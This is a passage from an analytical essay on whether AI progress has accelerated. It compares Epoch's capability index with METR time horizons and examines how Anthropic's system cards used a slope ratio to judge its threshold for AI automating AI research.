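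The date is a little odd because reasoning models are the obvious explanation for faster progress, but the first of them, OpenAI's o1, appeared only in September 2024. The discrepancy may come from the shape of the fitted curve, which is two joined lines and so can't jump. If capability jumped in the autumn, the best fit would start to climb faster some months earlier.

The doubling time of METR's time horizons fell at about the same time, from about 7 months to 4, which makes progress 1.75 times as fast. Under Ho and colleagues' formula for converting capability into a time horizon, their slopes correspond to doubling times of 6.4 months before the break and 3.3 months after it, close to METR's figures. Some of this agreement is expected because they fitted the formula to METR's horizons, but the fit did not determine when the break occurred.

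One interpretation is that the two measures confirm each other, since METR's relies on how long people take to complete tasks and Ho and colleagues' does not. If the apparent acceleration had come from one team's choice of tests, the other team probably would not have found it.

Lewis, however, regards the two graphs as essentially the same apart from the vertical axis. On this view, their agreement may only show that the way people build tests distorts both measures in the same way. Nearly all the tests are self-contained tasks that a computer can score. Reinforcement learning works best on such tasks because the developer can reward correct answers automatically. Both graphs would then bend upwards even if models' progress on work without a clear right answer had not sped up.

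The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes may also have added to the bend, because a model can cross it with only a small gain in capability. GPT-4o was still in that stretch in May 2024, with a horizon of under 10 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was past it by February 2025, with a horizon of 60 minutes. But the flat stretch can't explain all of the faster pace, because the horizon then doubled every 3.7 months well above that range, reaching 320 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 by November 2025.

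Another possibility is that developers began to train more heavily for popular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues estimated models' capability separately from nine recent benchmarks that leading developers report and ten that they don't. The estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. By the time GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the steeper slope had raised capability about 0.45 units above the old trend. Training for the tests might therefore account for roughly a quarter of that gain, but probably not most of it.

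I would put more weight on the timing than on the exact ratio.

Adding some early models lowers the ratio from 1.95 to 1.7, but the change falls in the spring or summer of 2024 in both versions of the analysis.

### A slope in a safety decision

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for AI that automates AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or if it speeds up AI progress dramatically, for example by fitting two years of progress into one. In April 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's capabilities and risks, used a slope ratio to help judge the second condition.

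Anthropic calculates the ratio from its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few models and tests link the internal and public results, so AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's. Outsiders also can't easily check the scores, because Anthropic published them only in a plot. A statistical consultant who writes as abstatisticalconsulting had to extract them from that plot for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

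Anthropic fitted two lines to its own frontier models and tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The slope after the break was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. It rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break one model later, at Opus 4.6.

The highest ratio depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, since no other model came out after Opus 4.6. It also depends on the date assigned to Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model on April 7, two months after Opus 4.6, but its staff had been using an early version since February 24. If that version was equally capable, dating the model from February 24 would make the final slope about three times as steep.

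Mythos Preview's score is also uncertain, because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it. Anthropic repeated the fit 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks, and the model's error bars were large. Anthropic says its greatest uncertainty is the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could give the model's strengths more or less weight.

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards but gave four reasons for thinking that AI research assistance had not doubled its pace:

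- Staff involved in the advances said that they had made them without significant help from AI models. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic keeps the details secret and admits that it is the hardest part to substantiate publicly.
- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models. Any help from Mythos Preview itself would show up only in its successors.
- Technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute for experiments. Anthropic estimates that overall progress would double only if the gain in productivity were roughly ten times larger.
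- Early reports of major discoveries by the model shrank on inspection. In some cases it had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified.

The third reason implies a rather weak link between productivity and progress. If the relation is a power law,

progress multiplier = productivity multiplier^e

and a 40-fold gain in productivity is needed to double progress, then e is about 0.19. A fourfold gain would speed up progress by only 1.3 times. If e were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would be enough to reach the threshold. Much therefore depends on an estimate that outsiders can't check, and Anthropic says it holds its conclusion with less confidence than for any earlier model.

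### One high point or a new pace

A single model above the trend can mean either that progress has sped up or that it jumped once and will continue at the old rate. Later models are needed to tell which happened, because two lines ending at that model are consistent with both. If the pace of 67.4 points a year had continued for another six months, the frontier would have moved a further 26 points above the old line. After a one-off jump, it would have stayed about as far above the line as Mythos Preview was.

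Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, reports that a line through the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead, while Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above it, within the usual scatter. Opus 4.7's result is weak evidence against a faster pace, because the model belongs to a different class from Mythos Preview and came out too soon to benefit much from Mythos Preview's help.

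In August, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*, an internal model that Anthropic called Model 2 was only 1.5 AECI points ahead of Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic had released in June. He equates this with about a month of progress. At 67.4 points a year, two months would have added about 11 points. But Model 2 did much better than its predecessors on a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built it for research and neglected its general skills. If so, a general index would understate the ability that matters for this threshold.

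In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the acceleration of its internal AI research as in line with current trends. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace attributable to AI. This does not establish that progress was steady, because it does not rule out a temporary speed-up or a lasting one with another cause.

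### On trend on one index, ahead on another

Epoch AI's public index shows no comparable speed-up. It rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch AI puts the average since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and an earlier analysis put it at about 15 since April 2024. If the pace had doubled to 30 points a year when GPT-5 came out, the index would have reached about 182 by September 2026. An error of a few points in Astra's score would not account for the 15-point difference, but a speed-up that began in the summer of 2026 could be too recent to detect.

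The two indexes can both be right, because they follow different frontiers. Anthropic compares each of its models with its earlier ones, while the public index follows the best model from any developer. A company that catches up with its rivals therefore produces a jump on its own index and little or no change on the public one.

They also contain different tests. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) builds a separate index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead. If a model were 7 months ahead in cybersecurity and exactly on trend in everything else, an index that gave cybersecurity half the weight would put it about 3.5 months ahead. An index that gave cybersecurity a tenth of the weight would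 put it less than a month ahead, which is too little to notice.

Even within one field, a jump in capability can go unnoticed until someone writes harder tests. Early comparisons found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equally good at cybersecurity, partly because both scored near the maximum on many of the benchmarks. New benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym then showed a large gap. Some of the confusion also came from testers using an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 in ability.

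### A straight line can hide help from AI

Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out a speedup caused by AI, arguing that if general progress has not sped up, AI can't be speeding it up. The simulations support part of this reasoning, since the absence of an alarm is fairly good evidence against a doubling. But a slope ratio compares current progress with past progress, whereas measuring AI's contribution requires comparing current progress with how fast it would be without AI.

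Those comparisons can give different answers. Suppose new ideas are getting harder to find, and progress without AI assistance would have slowed from 15 points a year to 8. If AI makes research 1.9 times as productive overall, progress stays at about 15 points a year and the graph remains straight, even though AI is nearly doubling the pace.

In November 2026, METR estimated that AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, and Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz cites METR's estimate against that decision. The estimate is for a different internal model, but he considers the two reasonably close in capability. To settle such a dispute, an evaluator would need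 evidence from the research itself, such as how long similar projects take with and without AI.
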